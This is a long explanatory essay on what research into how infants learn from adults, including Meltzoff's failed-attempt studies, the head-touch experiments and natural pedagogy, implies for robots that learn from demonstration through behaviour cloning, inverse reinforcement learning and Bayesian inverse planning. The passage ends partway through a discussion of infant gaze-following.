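# What research on how children learn from teachers implies for machines that learn from demonstration

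## How machines and children learn by watching others

Learning from demonstration means training a machine on examples of a person, or some other expert, performing a task. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than writing instructions for it. Most adults can fold a shirt, for instance, but very few could write down the arm movements. Children also pick up many skills by watching adults, whether or not the adults mean to teach. Developmental psychologists study what children learn this way. Their findings may matter to engineers because both children and machines see what a person did and have to work out what the person was trying to achieve.

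An adult taps the top of a closed box, lifts the lid and takes out a toy. A watcher could learn the movements (a tap, then a lift), the result (an open box), the goal (getting the toy) or a rule (people tap boxes of this kind before opening them). All four lessons lead to much the same behaviour on this box, but they lead to different behaviour on a second box that has a drawer in its side instead of a lid. A watcher that learned only the movements taps the top and reaches for a lid that is not there, while one that learned the rule taps the top and then pulls the drawer. If the toy is already on the table, a watcher that learned the goal leaves the box alone.

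Psychologists now mostly reserve the word "imitation" for copying another person's body movements. Emulation means reproducing the outcome without copying the movements. If a child sees an adult lift a lid with a flat palm and then prises it up with her fingertips, she is emulating the adult. Engineers use "imitation" more loosely. In robotics, "imitation learning" covers any method that learns from demonstrations, including methods that copy no movement.

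How much a learner should copy depends partly on how much of the mechanism it can see. Causal opacity means that a learner cannot see how an action produces its result. When someone taps a box before opening it, a child can see that the tap does nothing if the box is transparent, but if the box is opaque, the tap might release a hidden latch. Much of human technology is opaque even to its users. In parts of Africa and South America, cooks make cassava safe to eat through a long sequence of cutting, soaking and drying, with little understanding of how the steps remove the plant's cyanide. A learner who skipped a step because it looked pointless could fall ill. Children sometimes copy even the steps they can see are unnecessary, which psychologists call overimitation.

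To work out which features of children's learning would help a machine infer goals from human examples, we need a precise statement of what the machine is inferring, which the field of machine learning provides.

### States, policies and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by six parts: a set of states (the situations an agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The reward function R describes what the agent is trying to achieve or avoid by assigning a number to every step. A policy π is a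 rule for which action to take in each state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward one step later multiplied by γ, two steps later by γ², and so on. An optimal policy takes only actions that maximize this total.

The box needs three states: closed and untapped, closed and tapped, and open. The two actions are tapping the box and lifting the lid. The adult's policy is to tap in the first state and lift the lid in the second.

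### Copying the action or inferring the reward

Behaviour cloning learns a policy by predicting the demonstrator's action in each situation, with no model of the goal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The engineer collects pairs of states and expert actions, then chooses a type of model, such as a neural network, and a loss, which measures how far the model's predicted actions are from the expert's. An optimiser then adjusts the model until the loss is small. For the box, the resulting policy is the adult's two-line rule, which doesn't mention toys.

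The method is simple and works well in states close to those in the demonstrations. Its best-known weakness is that small errors accumulate. A robot that drifts slightly off the expert's path reaches states the expert never visited, predicts worse there, and drifts further. One remedy is DAgger, an algorithm that lets the robot run its own policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states the robot reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains the policy. The data then cover the states the robot reaches, but the policy still has no representation of what the expert wanted.

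Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that would explain a demonstrator's actions, and the machine then computes a policy that earns a high reward under that function. In practice, most algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward function to better explain the demonstrations and adjusting the policy to earn more of the current reward, until neither changes much. Gammelli and colleagues compare IRL with behaviour cloning using the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Behaviour cloning learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't tell the robot what to do at a junction the expert never passed. IRL can learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and the robot can apply that preference to streets that appear in no demonstration.

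The difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same demonstration. The table below shows this for the box, with γ = 0.9. Each row gives a different account of the adult and the box, and the last two columns give the value of each course of action under that account.

| What earns reward | Does the lid need the tap? | Lift first | Tap, then lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the box earns 1 | No | 1 | 0.9 |
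| Opening the box earns 1 | Yes | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| The first tap earns 0.5, opening earns 1 | No | 1 | 1.4 |
| Opening earns 1, but only after a tap | No | 0 | 0.9 |
| Nothing earns anything | No | 0 | 0 |

If the adult acts optimally, the demonstration rules out only the first row, where the tap just delays the reward. In the second row the tap releases a latch. (The 0.81 is the value of trying the lid, failing, and then tapping and lifting.) In the third the adult likes tapping, and in the fourth the adult is following a rule. The last row also fits, because when no action earns any reward, tapping is as good as anything else. IRL algorithms need a further criterion to exclude this degenerate case. Some select a reward under which the expert beats other policies by a clear margin. Others select the distribution over behaviour that adds the fewest assumptions to what the learner has observed.

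Even the first row becomes possible again if the learner allows for mistakes. An IRL algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions depend on the reward. A common alternative to perfect optimality is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. A larger β means fewer mistakes. In the first row, lifting at once has Q = 1 and tapping has Q = 0.9. With β = 10, the adult taps about 27% of the time, so a single tap is unsurprising. With β = 50, the figure falls below 1%, and a tap is good evidence that the adult has some other reason for tapping. The goal the learner infers therefore depends on how careful it assumes the adult to be.

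More demonstrations of the same kind do not remove the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows this by counting, for agents whose choices are random in a known way. With n states and k actions, a reward function that depends on both contains n × k numbers, but a complete description of the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent ones. That leaves n numbers free, or three of six for the box. Some of this freedom comes from potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the additions come to the same total whatever the agent does. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this type from small tables of states to much more general state and action spaces, and again finds that the demonstrations determine the reward only up to such changes. The 2021 paper also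 shows that more varied demonstrations can help, because observing agents with suitably different discount rates, or in environments that work differently, can determine the reward up to a constant.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard behavioural models, this ambiguity does no harm as long as the machine uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but that nothing guarantees good behaviour in a new environment. The table shows why. If the top of the box is padded so that nobody can tap it, an agent that likes tapping but also wants the box open will still lift the lid, while an agent that values opening only after a tap will have no reason to. They also find that even mild errors about the transition function or the discount rate can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Causal opacity is therefore a problem for reward inference as much as for copying,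 because a learner that does not know about the latch, and assumes the lid would have opened anyway, will conclude that the adult enjoys tapping.

A robot that only needs to perform as well as the expert can roughly match the expert's totals for the things that might matter, such as minutes on fast roads and stops at junctions. An IRL method called apprenticeship learning does this, and it guarantees performance close to the expert's even when the recovered reward is wrong. When the aim is to learn what a person wants, though, a wrong reward is a failure even if the driving looks good.

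### Robots trained on demonstrations

Most large robot models of 2025 and 2026 are closer to behaviour cloning than to IRL. The dominant design is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works on these and related systems. Developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots, many of them steered remotely by people. The datasets have grown quickly. RT-1, a forerunner from 2022, learned from about 130,000 recorded episodes. π0, from 2024, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, and LingBot-VLA, from 2026, from about 20,000. One recent model in NVIDIA's GR00T series also learned from 20,000 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands.

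Developers by default adapt a model to a particular robot or task by training it on more demonstrations, though sometimes only a few are needed. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that engineers can adapt Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 to a new robot body with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training. Google has since announced another vision-language-action model, which Parada (2026) presents in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as the company's most capable. Reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves from the results of its own attempts, is a newer addition at this scale. Kadam and Parsa describe one such method that more than doubled the work rate on the hardest of its tasks and roughly halved the failures. Imitation is therefore no longer the only training method, though it remains the base.

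*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence that learns to give high probability to the actions recorded in its training data, given recent camera images and a prompt. These data include failed attempts, clumsy demonstrations and runs by earlier models. To keep the model from averaging good and bad behavior, human annotators score episodes for quality from 1 to 5 and mark the mistakes, and these labels go into the prompt during training. In use, the goal is set in the prompt, which specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Without further training on the individual tasks, the model makes espresso, folds laundry and builds boxes as well as specialist models trained with reinforcement learning.

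That is a strong result for learning by prediction, and it weakens any claim that robots must infer goals to be useful. But people supplied the goal in the instruction and judged which examples were worth copying. Ai and colleagues note that when the data always show the same behaviour in a given scene, models often repeat that behaviour whatever the instruction. They tested this by asking for the reverse of a familiar chore, with rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish bin. π0.7 did considerably better than its predecessors, so wider data and richer prompts reduce the problem.

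In some tasks, a robot must infer a person's goal from their behaviour, without an instruction that names it. *Robotic Assistant* (An, Yang and Katzschmann, 2025) adapted an open vision-language-action model so that a robot would pick up whichever of two cubes a person pointed at and then hand it over. The training set contained 60 pick-up demonstrations for each cube. With a person who had not appeared in the training data, the robot completed the sequence in one of ten trials and failed to recognise which cube the person meant in the other nine. The model appears to have learned how one particular person pointed, without learning that pointing shows which object a person wants. Ten trials from a small project are weak evidence of how a larger model would perform, and the researchers expect more varied data to help.

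### How psychologists find out what a child has learned

Engineers can inspect a robot's training objective, but psychologists have to work from behaviour. With infants who cannot yet speak or handle objects well, that behaviour is often looking. In a typical looking-time experiment, an infant sits on a parent's lap and watches the same event repeatedly until attention drops. The experimenter then changes one thing. For example, after infants have repeatedly watched an adult tap and open a box, some might see the adult open it without tapping, and others might see the adult tap it without opening it. If infants look longer at the second change, the experimenter has some evidence that the opening mattered more than the tap to how they understood the event. The measure is indirect, because infants may also look longer when a scene contains more movement or an unfamiliar shape. A good design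 therefore matches the events on everything except the feature in question. Looking time also does not show what the infant would do with the box.

Researchers use action-copying tasks with older infants and preschoolers. An adult demonstrates actions on an object, such as a box, and then gives it to the child, sometimes after a delay. Observers score from video which actions the child performs. The scores mean little without a baseline group that gets the same object but sees no demonstration, because small children hit boxes without being shown. Suppose 14 of 20 children tap the box after the demonstration. The demonstration explains very little if 12 of 20 children in the baseline group also tap it, but a lot if only 2 do.

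A baseline group does not show what kind of learning took place, since an adult handling a box may just make it more interesting. Two other designs help separate the possibilities. In a two-action test, half the children see the adult lift the lid with the whole hand and half see a fingertip grip. If each group favours the grip it saw, the children are imitating in the narrow sense of copying a movement. In a ghost control, the lid rises with nobody touching it. Children who then open the box as readily as those who saw the adult have learned from the result and need not have copied any movement. The choice of comparison has also mattered in research on newborns. Reports from the 1970s onwards that newborns copy facial gestures looked convincing until researchers compared one gesture directly with another. Most such comparisons have found no reliable copying, although defenders of the original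 finding dispute the methods.

In all of these experiments, the psychologist faces a version of the IRL problem. A child who taps the box may believe that tapping opens the lid, may enjoy tapping, or may think that the adult expects it, and watching one child with one box is not enough to tell which. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters make the box transparent, give the adult a reason for the odd action, or send the adult out of the room. The identifiability results suggest that machines should likewise watch the demonstrator under conditions where the competing explanations predict different actions.

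## Working out what a demonstrator is trying to do

When an action fails, copying the movement does not achieve the goal. If an adult tugs at the lid of a box three times and her fingers slip off each time, a watcher that copies her movements will let its own fingers slip, while one that has worked out her goal will open the box.

*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) used failures of this kind in an experiment with 40 toddlers aged 18 months, who were too young to describe what they had seen. Each child was tested with five unfamiliar objects, including a wooden dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard and a cylinder with a string of beads that fitted inside it. Ten children saw an adult complete the target act with each object. Another ten saw him try and fail three times, his hand slipping off the end of the dumbbell or the beads landing beside the cylinder. He showed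 no frustration in his words or face. Ten more saw him handle the objects for the same length of time without trying to do anything in particular. The last ten got the objects with no demonstration.

The children then had 20 seconds with each object. Those who had seen only failures completed the act on 80% of trials, mostly without trial and error. The figure was 76% for children who had seen the act succeed, 20% for those who had seen the aimless handling and 24% for those who had seen no demonstration. However, nine of the ten children who saw the aimless handling copied at least one of its odd movements, such as pushing the two ends of the dumbbell inwards. So toddlers of this age do copy movements, at least when they can see no further purpose in them.

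In a second experiment, with 60 children, Meltzoff compared a person with a machine. A small box with two mechanical arms gripped the dumbbell, pulled and slipped off, much as the adult's hands had done. After watching the person fail, 60% of the children pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with only 10% after watching the machine fail, although both groups had watched almost continuously. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds see goals behind the movements of people but not behind those of inanimate objects. This distinction is probably too sharp, because *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* (2024) reviews experiments in which infants from six and a half months identified the goals of a humanoid robot. Meltzoff's device, by contrast, looked nothing like a person.

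Toddlers might also finish the act because of what they learn about the objects, without considering what the adult wanted. For example, seeing beads dangle over the rim of a cylinder makes it fairly obvious where they can go. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, rebuilt Meltzoff's five objects and added two conditions. In one, 19-month-olds saw each object before and after the target act while a screen hid the adult's hands. In the other, infants saw the relevant parts close together, but saw neither a success nor a failed attempt. Over the full 20 seconds, both groups produced as many target acts as infants who had seen a failed attempt or a full demonstration. When Huang and colleagues counted only each infant's first action, the infants who had seen the full demonstration produced the most target acts.

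Meltzoff's result is therefore easy to reproduce, but it doesn't prove that toddlers infer intentions. Huang and colleagues cite one earlier experiment that points the other way, in which infants of 12 and 18 months who saw only the finished state of the objects rarely produced the act. But those infants never saw the objects' starting state.

A robot could benefit from either way of working out the goal as long as the object has one obvious use, but many objects have several. If someone fumbles with a jar and a spoon, the objects alone don't show whether the person wants to fill the jar or empty it, and the direction of the failed movement may be the only evidence.

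The same movement can be a means to an end in one setting and the goal in another. Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005), in *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, played an imitation game in which an adult made a toy mouse hop across a mat, with sound effects. For some infants the mouse ended up in a toy house, and for others it ended up in the same spot with no house there. When there was a house, infants of both ages usually just put the mouse in it and ignored the hopping and the noises. Without a house, they copied both. Behaviour cloning would learn to hop in either case. The result is consistent with infants reading the adult's goal but doesn't establish it, because an infant who simply likes putting toys into houses would also skip the hopping.

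### The head-touch experiment

The best-known evidence that infants judge whether an action makes sense grew out of looking-time studies. Infants of 9 and 12 months repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a block to reach a larger circle. Then the block disappeared. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped, with nothing in its way, than when it took the straight path, even though the straight path was new. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra explained this by a principle of rational action, under which infants expect an agent to take the most efficient available route to its goal.

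An experiment that Meltzoff published in 1988 seemed to contradict the principle. Infants of 14 months saw an adult light up a box by leaning forward and pressing it with the forehead. A week later, two-thirds of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, suspected that the infants did this because the adult's hands had been free. From the infant's point of view, an adult who used her head when she could have used her hands must have had a reason. If her hands were busy, that would explain why she used her head.

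Gergely and colleagues tested 27 infants of the same age. The adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket. For 13 infants she laid it over her shoulders and left her hands free in front of her, and for 14 she held it closed with both hands. She then lit a lamp three times with her forehead for both groups. A week later, 9 of the 13 infants who had seen her hands free (69%) copied the head touch, compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen her hands occupied (21%). (The 2001 paper prints the percentages as 75 and 27, but its counts and test statistic match the 69 and 21 in the same team's better-known 2002 report.) The team called this rational imitation, which means copying an unusual action only when the demonstrator's circumstances do not explain it.

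Every infant in both groups also pressed the lamp with a hand. Nine of the 12 who copied the head touch had already lit the lamp by hand, so they can't have thought the forehead was necessary. Gergely and colleagues suggest that these infants were trying to discover what advantage the head had, or were communicating with the adult. Of the 11 infants who did not copy the adult with the blanket, six pointed at her, often smiling or giggling. The researchers take this as a sign that the infants remembered the head touch and chose not to repeat it.

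Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, found a similar pattern with a different obstacle. An adult made a toy dog walk up to the door of a toy house and then jump in through the chimney. The door was locked during the demonstration for 16 infants and open for another 16. It was always open when the infant's turn came. Thirteen of the infants who had seen an open door used the chimney, compared with seven of those who had seen a locked one. But the groups did not differ significantly on the first trial, only after the infants had seen the whole demonstration a second time. This suggests that 12-month-olds don't draw the inference quickly, if they draw it at all.

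### Simpler explanations

Markus Paulus and colleagues argued that infants copy an action when it matches something their own bodies already do, which is called motor resonance. Infants put their hands on the table for balance when they lean forward to touch a lamp with their heads. The adult with free hands had done the same, but the adult in the blanket had not. Paulus and colleagues added new conditions to separate posture from constraint. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) summarises them. In one, the adult held a ball in each hand but rested both hands on the table. In another, she held her empty hands in the air. Infants copied most often when the adult's hands were on the table, whether or not she was holding anything. In a later experiment, the group mounted the lamp so that infants could reach it with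 their heads without leaning on their hands, and the difference between conditions disappeared.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, proposed that the blanket distracted the infants. An adult wrapped to the neck looks strange, and an infant looking at the blanket may take in less of the head touch. They repeated the two original conditions and added two more, with 58 infants in all. In one new condition, the adult put the blanket on before a five-minute warm-up and played ball with the infant without using her hands, so that her appearance was familiar by the time she lit the lamp. In the other, her hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table. The table below gives the number of infants who copied the head touch, alongside the result expected under each account.

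| What the infant saw | Rational imitation | Motor resonance | Distraction | Infants who copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | Many | Many | Many | 10 of 14 |
| Hands holding a new blanket | Few | Few | Few | 4 of 14 |
| Hands holding a familiar blanket | Few | Few | Many | 11 of 15 |
| Hands free, smiley faces on the table | Many | Many | Fewer | 8 of 15 |

The familiar blanket provides the stronger evidence. The adult's hands were just as busy, and the infants had more time to notice this, yet they copied her as often as when her hands were free. Beisert and colleagues conclude that this result rules out rational imitation. The smiley faces gave weaker support because 8 of 15 infants copied her, a rate that did not differ significantly from either of the original conditions.

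The distraction account has difficulties too. Many of the infants who did not copy the head touch pointed at the adult a week later, which would be odd if they had failed to take it in, although pointing is an uncertain sign of memory. According to *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* (2025), several studies have found no correlation between how long children under two look at an action and whether they copy it. A distracting blanket also can't explain the results of the chimney experiment, because nobody in it wore one. A defender of rational imitation could also argue that an adult who has just played ball for five minutes without using her hands no longer looks constrained, just eccentric. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) criticize the motor resonance account in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, arguing that other explanations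 fit the results that Paulus and colleagues rely on.

Heimann and colleagues ran two further studies, one with 30 children in a laboratory (mean age 16.6 months) and one with 33 children at home or in day care (mean age 13.3 months). About half of the first group and 42% of the second copied the head touch after a delay, and whether the adult's hands were visible or covered made no significant difference. Only ten children in the laboratory study saw visible hands, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The adult also never said she was cold, so the children may not have understood why she had a blanket. *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors* (2012) reports another case in which the prediction failed. Infants the same age as those in Gergely's study saw an adult with free hands hit a cup with her elbow, but they hit it with their hands.

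The difference seems to be real with the original procedure. Across the first study and Beisert's repetition, 19 of 27 infants copied the head touch when the demonstrator's hands were free, compared with 7 of 28 when they were occupied. Paulus and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. The cause is unsettled because none of the three accounts fits every result, so an engineer should not cite the head touch as proof that one-year-olds reason about efficiency.

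### Inverse planning

The reasoning that Gergely and colleagues attributed to infants is still useful for machines because it can be stated exactly. In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum set it out as inverse planning, an account of how people infer goals from actions, which they tested with adults. Inverse planning works backwards from actions to goals. For each possible goal, the observer works out how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way, then favours the goals that make the actions likely.

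The observer needs a model of the actor for this. The usual choice is a noisily rational actor, who tends to pick the better action but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Boltzmann rationality is the standard version. The observer also needs a prior, which is how probable each goal was before anyone moved. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | action, situation) ∝ P(action | goal, situation) × P(goal)

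The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to divide by the total over all goals. Suppose the adult has one of two goals: to touch the lamp with her head, or just to light it. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of the head-touch goal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of using the head if the goal is a head touch | 0.95 | 0.95 |
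| Chance of using the head if the goal is to light the lamp | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Head-touch goal: prior × chance | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Lamp goal: prior × chance | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the head-touch goal after seeing the action | 0.83 | 0.21 |

The adult makes the same movement in both columns. With free hands, someone who only wanted light would hardly ever use her forehead, so the observer concludes that the head touch was probably the point. With occupied hands, either goal would produce the head touch, so the observer learns almost nothing. The closeness of the posteriors (0.83 and 0.21) to the infants' results (69% and 21%) doesn't matter, because it depends on the choice of prior. A prior of 0.5 would give 0.95 and 0.51. The posterior is also only a belief about the adult, so the observer needs a further rule to decide whether to copy her.

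The calculation also shows why the two original conditions could not settle the dispute about distraction. An infant who reasoned perfectly about the adult in the blanket would end up at 0.21, and one who missed the head touch while staring at the blanket would stay at the prior of 0.2, so their behaviour would look the same. To separate them, an experimenter needs something like Beisert's familiar blanket, which still constrains the adult but no longer distracts the infant.

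Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is the same calculation with reward functions in place of goals. For a reward function R and a set of demonstrations D in which the demonstrator took action a in situation s,

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × ∏ exp(βQ_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ_R(s, b))

The product runs over the observed actions, and the sum runs over every available action b. Q_R is the value of an action under R. With just two actions, head and hand, only the difference in their values matters. If Δ is the value of using the head minus the value of using a hand, the chance of using the head is 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). Suppose β is 2.94 and Δ is 1 under a reward for head touches. Under a reward for light, suppose Δ is −1 with free hands and 0.75 with occupied hands, since using an occupied hand would mean dropping the blanket. The formula then gives 0.95, 0.05 and 0.9, the chances in the table, and the posteriors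 follow as before.

So the learner has to know how the situation changes how hard each action is for the demonstrator. Without that knowledge, the two columns of the table are identical. Bayes' rule doesn't remove the ambiguity of IRL either, because when two reward functions predict the same behaviour, their relative probability depends only on the prior.

### A robot that infers the intent

Baker's observer chose among a short list of goals, but a household robot has no such list because a person at a table might be doing countless things, such as putting the utensils in the pot, upright, in order of size. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) extends inverse planning to such goals. The robot gets one to three demonstrations and no instruction, whereas π0.7 and similar models receive the goal in a prompt.

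The system represents the demonstrator's intent as an "explanation program", a short piece of Python code that takes a description of the objects in a scene and returns goals, ordered subgoals and constraints. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, looks at the demonstrations and proposes a set of candidate programs. A planner then scores each one by how sensible the demonstration would have been if that program were the true intent. The scores go back to the vision-language model, which revises the weak candidates, and after several rounds the system keeps the best. The rule behind the scoring is again Bayes', with programs in the place of goals:

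P(program | demonstrations) ∝ P(program) × ∏ P(demonstration | scene, program)

The second factor is the hard one to compute, and Zandonati and colleagues split it into two noisily rational choices. The demonstrator first picks a strategy, such as lifting the mug straight onto the coaster, and then picks the exact grasps and paths. Each choice has its own β. The model assigns a higher probability to strategies that can succeed in many low-effort ways than to those that depend on one lucky movement, on the assumption that people favor such strategies.

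To judge a strategy, the planner also works out what else the demonstrator could have done. If a person moves a cup by way of the sink, the sink is probably part of the task, unless the direct path was blocked. Gergely and colleagues credited infants with the same inference about the blanket. Finally, programs score higher if they are specific enough to explain details. If someone keeps a mug upright all the way to the coaster, the program "put the mug on the coaster" allows that movement but makes it unlikely, because most easy ways of moving a mug would tilt it. Adding "keep it upright" to the program makes the movement likely.

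Zandonati and colleagues first tested the system on 35 simulated two-dimensional tasks. Twenty-five were mainly spatial, such as moving all the red objects to one corner, and ten added conditions, counting or filtering. The comparison method used a vision-language model that revised its own proposals without any score from the planner. On the spatial tasks, the full system did the right thing in new scenes 30% of the time after one demonstration and 59% after three, compared with 19% and 22% for the comparison method. On the ten harder tasks, the full system succeeded 24% of the time after three demonstrations and the comparison method 14%. People who watched the demonstrations and wrote down what they thought the task was did better than the system's single best guess, though far from perfectly. The system matched them when it had five guesses to their one.

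The physical tests used a robot arm and four long sorting and tidying tasks. A person demonstrated each task by steering the arm through a virtual-reality headset for two to four minutes. The system found the right intent in three of the four tasks, with either one demonstration or three. Its plans for new scenes met the demonstrator's true aim 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the rationality score, the system never found the right intent, and success after three demonstrations fell to 10%. These success rates count correct plans in reconstructed scenes. The real arm failed in additional runs because it missed or dropped objects.

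Four tasks is a small sample, but the drop from 57% to 10% is large, and it comes from removing only the part that checks whether the demonstrator's behaviour made sense. This is better evidence for the value of goal inference in machines than the head-touch research. However, the planner covers only picking up, moving and placing objects, so the system cannot explain pouring or wiping. It also discards all but the top explanation at the end, although a robot that kept the others could ask the person which was right.

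### When the demonstrator is less rational than assumed

Every step of inverse planning depends on the model of the actor. A mismatch between that model and the demonstrator's actual behavior is called misspecification, and it has large effects even in the lamp example.

The simplest error is a wrong value of β. Halving β, which means assuming the adult is half as careful, lowers the probability of the head-touch goal after one demonstration with free hands from 0.83 to 0.52. Doubling it raises the probability to 0.99. The learner can't easily correct the error by watching the adult, because the chance of each action depends only on β multiplied by Δ. A careful person with weak preferences can therefore behave exactly like a careless person with strong ones. To tell them apart, the learner needs other evidence, such as how the same person acts in a task whose goal it already knows.

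Repeated mistakes do more damage, because Boltzmann rationality treats each mistake as independent of the others. Suppose an adult only wants light but wrongly believes that the lamp responds only to foreheads, so she uses her head every time. A learner that assumes she understands the lamp multiplies the odds of the head-touch goal by 19 at each demonstration, and the probability it assigns to this wrong goal rises from 0.83 to 0.99 and then to more than 0.999. A constraint that the learner cannot see has the same effect. A demonstrator who has a sore wrist or finds the headset controls awkward may take a detour that the planner can only treat as part of the task.

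The inferred goal also depends on the assumed costs. Zandonati and colleagues give the example of a person who drags a coaster closer before putting a mug on it. If effort is the only cost, lifting the mug straight across is the rational choice, so the dragging looks deliberate. If the risk of a spill is also a cost, dragging the coaster may just be a sensible way to get the mug onto it. Skalse and Abate's result about mild errors in the assumed environment is the general form of this problem.

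A model that treats the adult in the head-touch experiment as simply lighting a lamp, well or badly, may be misspecified, because it leaves out that she was doing it for an infant to see. Heimann and colleagues describe later experiments by members of the original team, in which whether the adult's hands were free had a much weaker effect when she neither spoke to the infant nor looked at the infant. The team now explains rational imitation partly by the infant's response to being addressed.

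## How infants recognise that they are being taught

When an adult catches an infant's eye, says hello and then taps a box, the infant has evidence, which a bystander lacks, that the adult wants the infant to see the tap. Csibra and Gergely (2009), in *Natural pedagogy*, argue that human infants come prepared to use this evidence. Their theory, also called natural pedagogy, addresses two problems. One is causal opacity, since a child who watches someone prepare cassava can't see which steps matter. The other is induction, since a child sees particular objects at one time and in one place, but useful knowledge has to cover other objects and places. A learner can generalise by watching many cases and working out what they share, but that is slow.

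Teaching lets a child learn something general from a single demonstration. For example, a child who is shown how to open one milk carton learns how to open others of that kind. Csibra and Gergely speculate that this way of learning evolved when our ancestors began using tools to make other tools, because watchers could no longer see what many of the actions were for. It only works if the demonstrator knows the right method and wants the child to learn it.

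The theory makes three claims about infants. First, they are sensitive to ostensive cues, which are signals that a message is meant for them. These include eye contact, infant-directed speech (the high, sing-song voice many adults use with babies) and prompt responses to what the infant does. Second, after such a cue, infants expect the adult to refer to something, so they look where the adult looks or points. Third, they tend to treat what the adult then shows them as general knowledge about a kind of thing, not just as a fact about the object in front of them. Gergely calls this tendency the genericity bias. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an infant could enjoy eye contact without expecting to learn anything from it.

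An experiment with toddlers shows what the theory adds to goal inference. Carpenter and colleagues had found that infants who saw a toy mouse hop into a house usually just put the mouse in the house. Csibra and Gergely describe a later version in which the adult first told toddlers that the mouse lived in the house, and the toddlers copied the hopping more often. Csibra and Gergely suggest that the toddlers assumed the adult would not bother to show them what she had just told them, so they took the hopping to be the new information.

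### Noticing the signal

Newborns look longer at a face looking at them than at one looking to the side, but not when the face is upside down. They also prefer infant-directed speech to ordinary adult speech, even when their parents were born deaf. By four months, an infant's brain responds in much the same way to a direct gaze as to a smile with raised eyebrows. Csibra and Gergely take this as a sign that infants treat both as the same kind of message.

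Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, accepts that infants respond to signals such as direct gaze but doubts that the response evolved for teaching. In the photographs shown to newborns, the dark patches of the irises were larger when the eyes faced forward, so newborns may have preferred those pictures simply because they looked more like faces. Newborns showed no preference for direct gaze when the head was turned, and many 4-month-olds in another study looked longer at averted eyes.

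Other animals have similar preferences. Rhesus monkeys seem to prefer eye contact at a week old. Newly hatched bobwhite quail are more likely to approach a recorded maternal call if they have heard it in response to their own distress calls. Nobody has shown that these species pass on general knowledge by communicating, so Heyes thinks the attraction to prompt responses is an old adaptation for social bonding. A simple explanation for the appeal of infant-directed speech is that human hearing matures first for high frequencies.

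Silverstein (2020), in *Evaluating the Replicability and Specificity of Evidence for Natural Pedagogy Theory*, describes a collaboration of many laboratories that confirmed that infants of 3 to 15 months prefer infant-directed speech. The recordings were in North American English, and the preference was strongest in North American infants and in older ones, so experience seems to matter too. Infants' sensitivity to ostensive cues is well established, but there is little evidence that it evolved to help them learn from teachers.

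### Following an adult's gaze

The best-known evidence that ostensive cues make infants expect a referent comes from a 2008 study by Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra. Six-month-old infants watched videos of a woman sitting between two toys. In some videos, she looked at the infant before turning to one of the toys. In others, a moving cartoon flower covered her face when she would have made eye contact. An eye-tracker recorded which toy the infant looked at first. Infants tended to follow the woman's gaze after eye contact, but not after the flower. In a second experiment, they tended to follow her gaze after infant-directed speech, but not after adult-directed speech.

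Csibra and Gergely concluded that young infants follow gaze because they expect communication to be about something, not by reflex. However, a cartoon flower could also have drawn attention away from the woman. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) therefore chose shivering as an action that would attract attention to her without addressing the infant.

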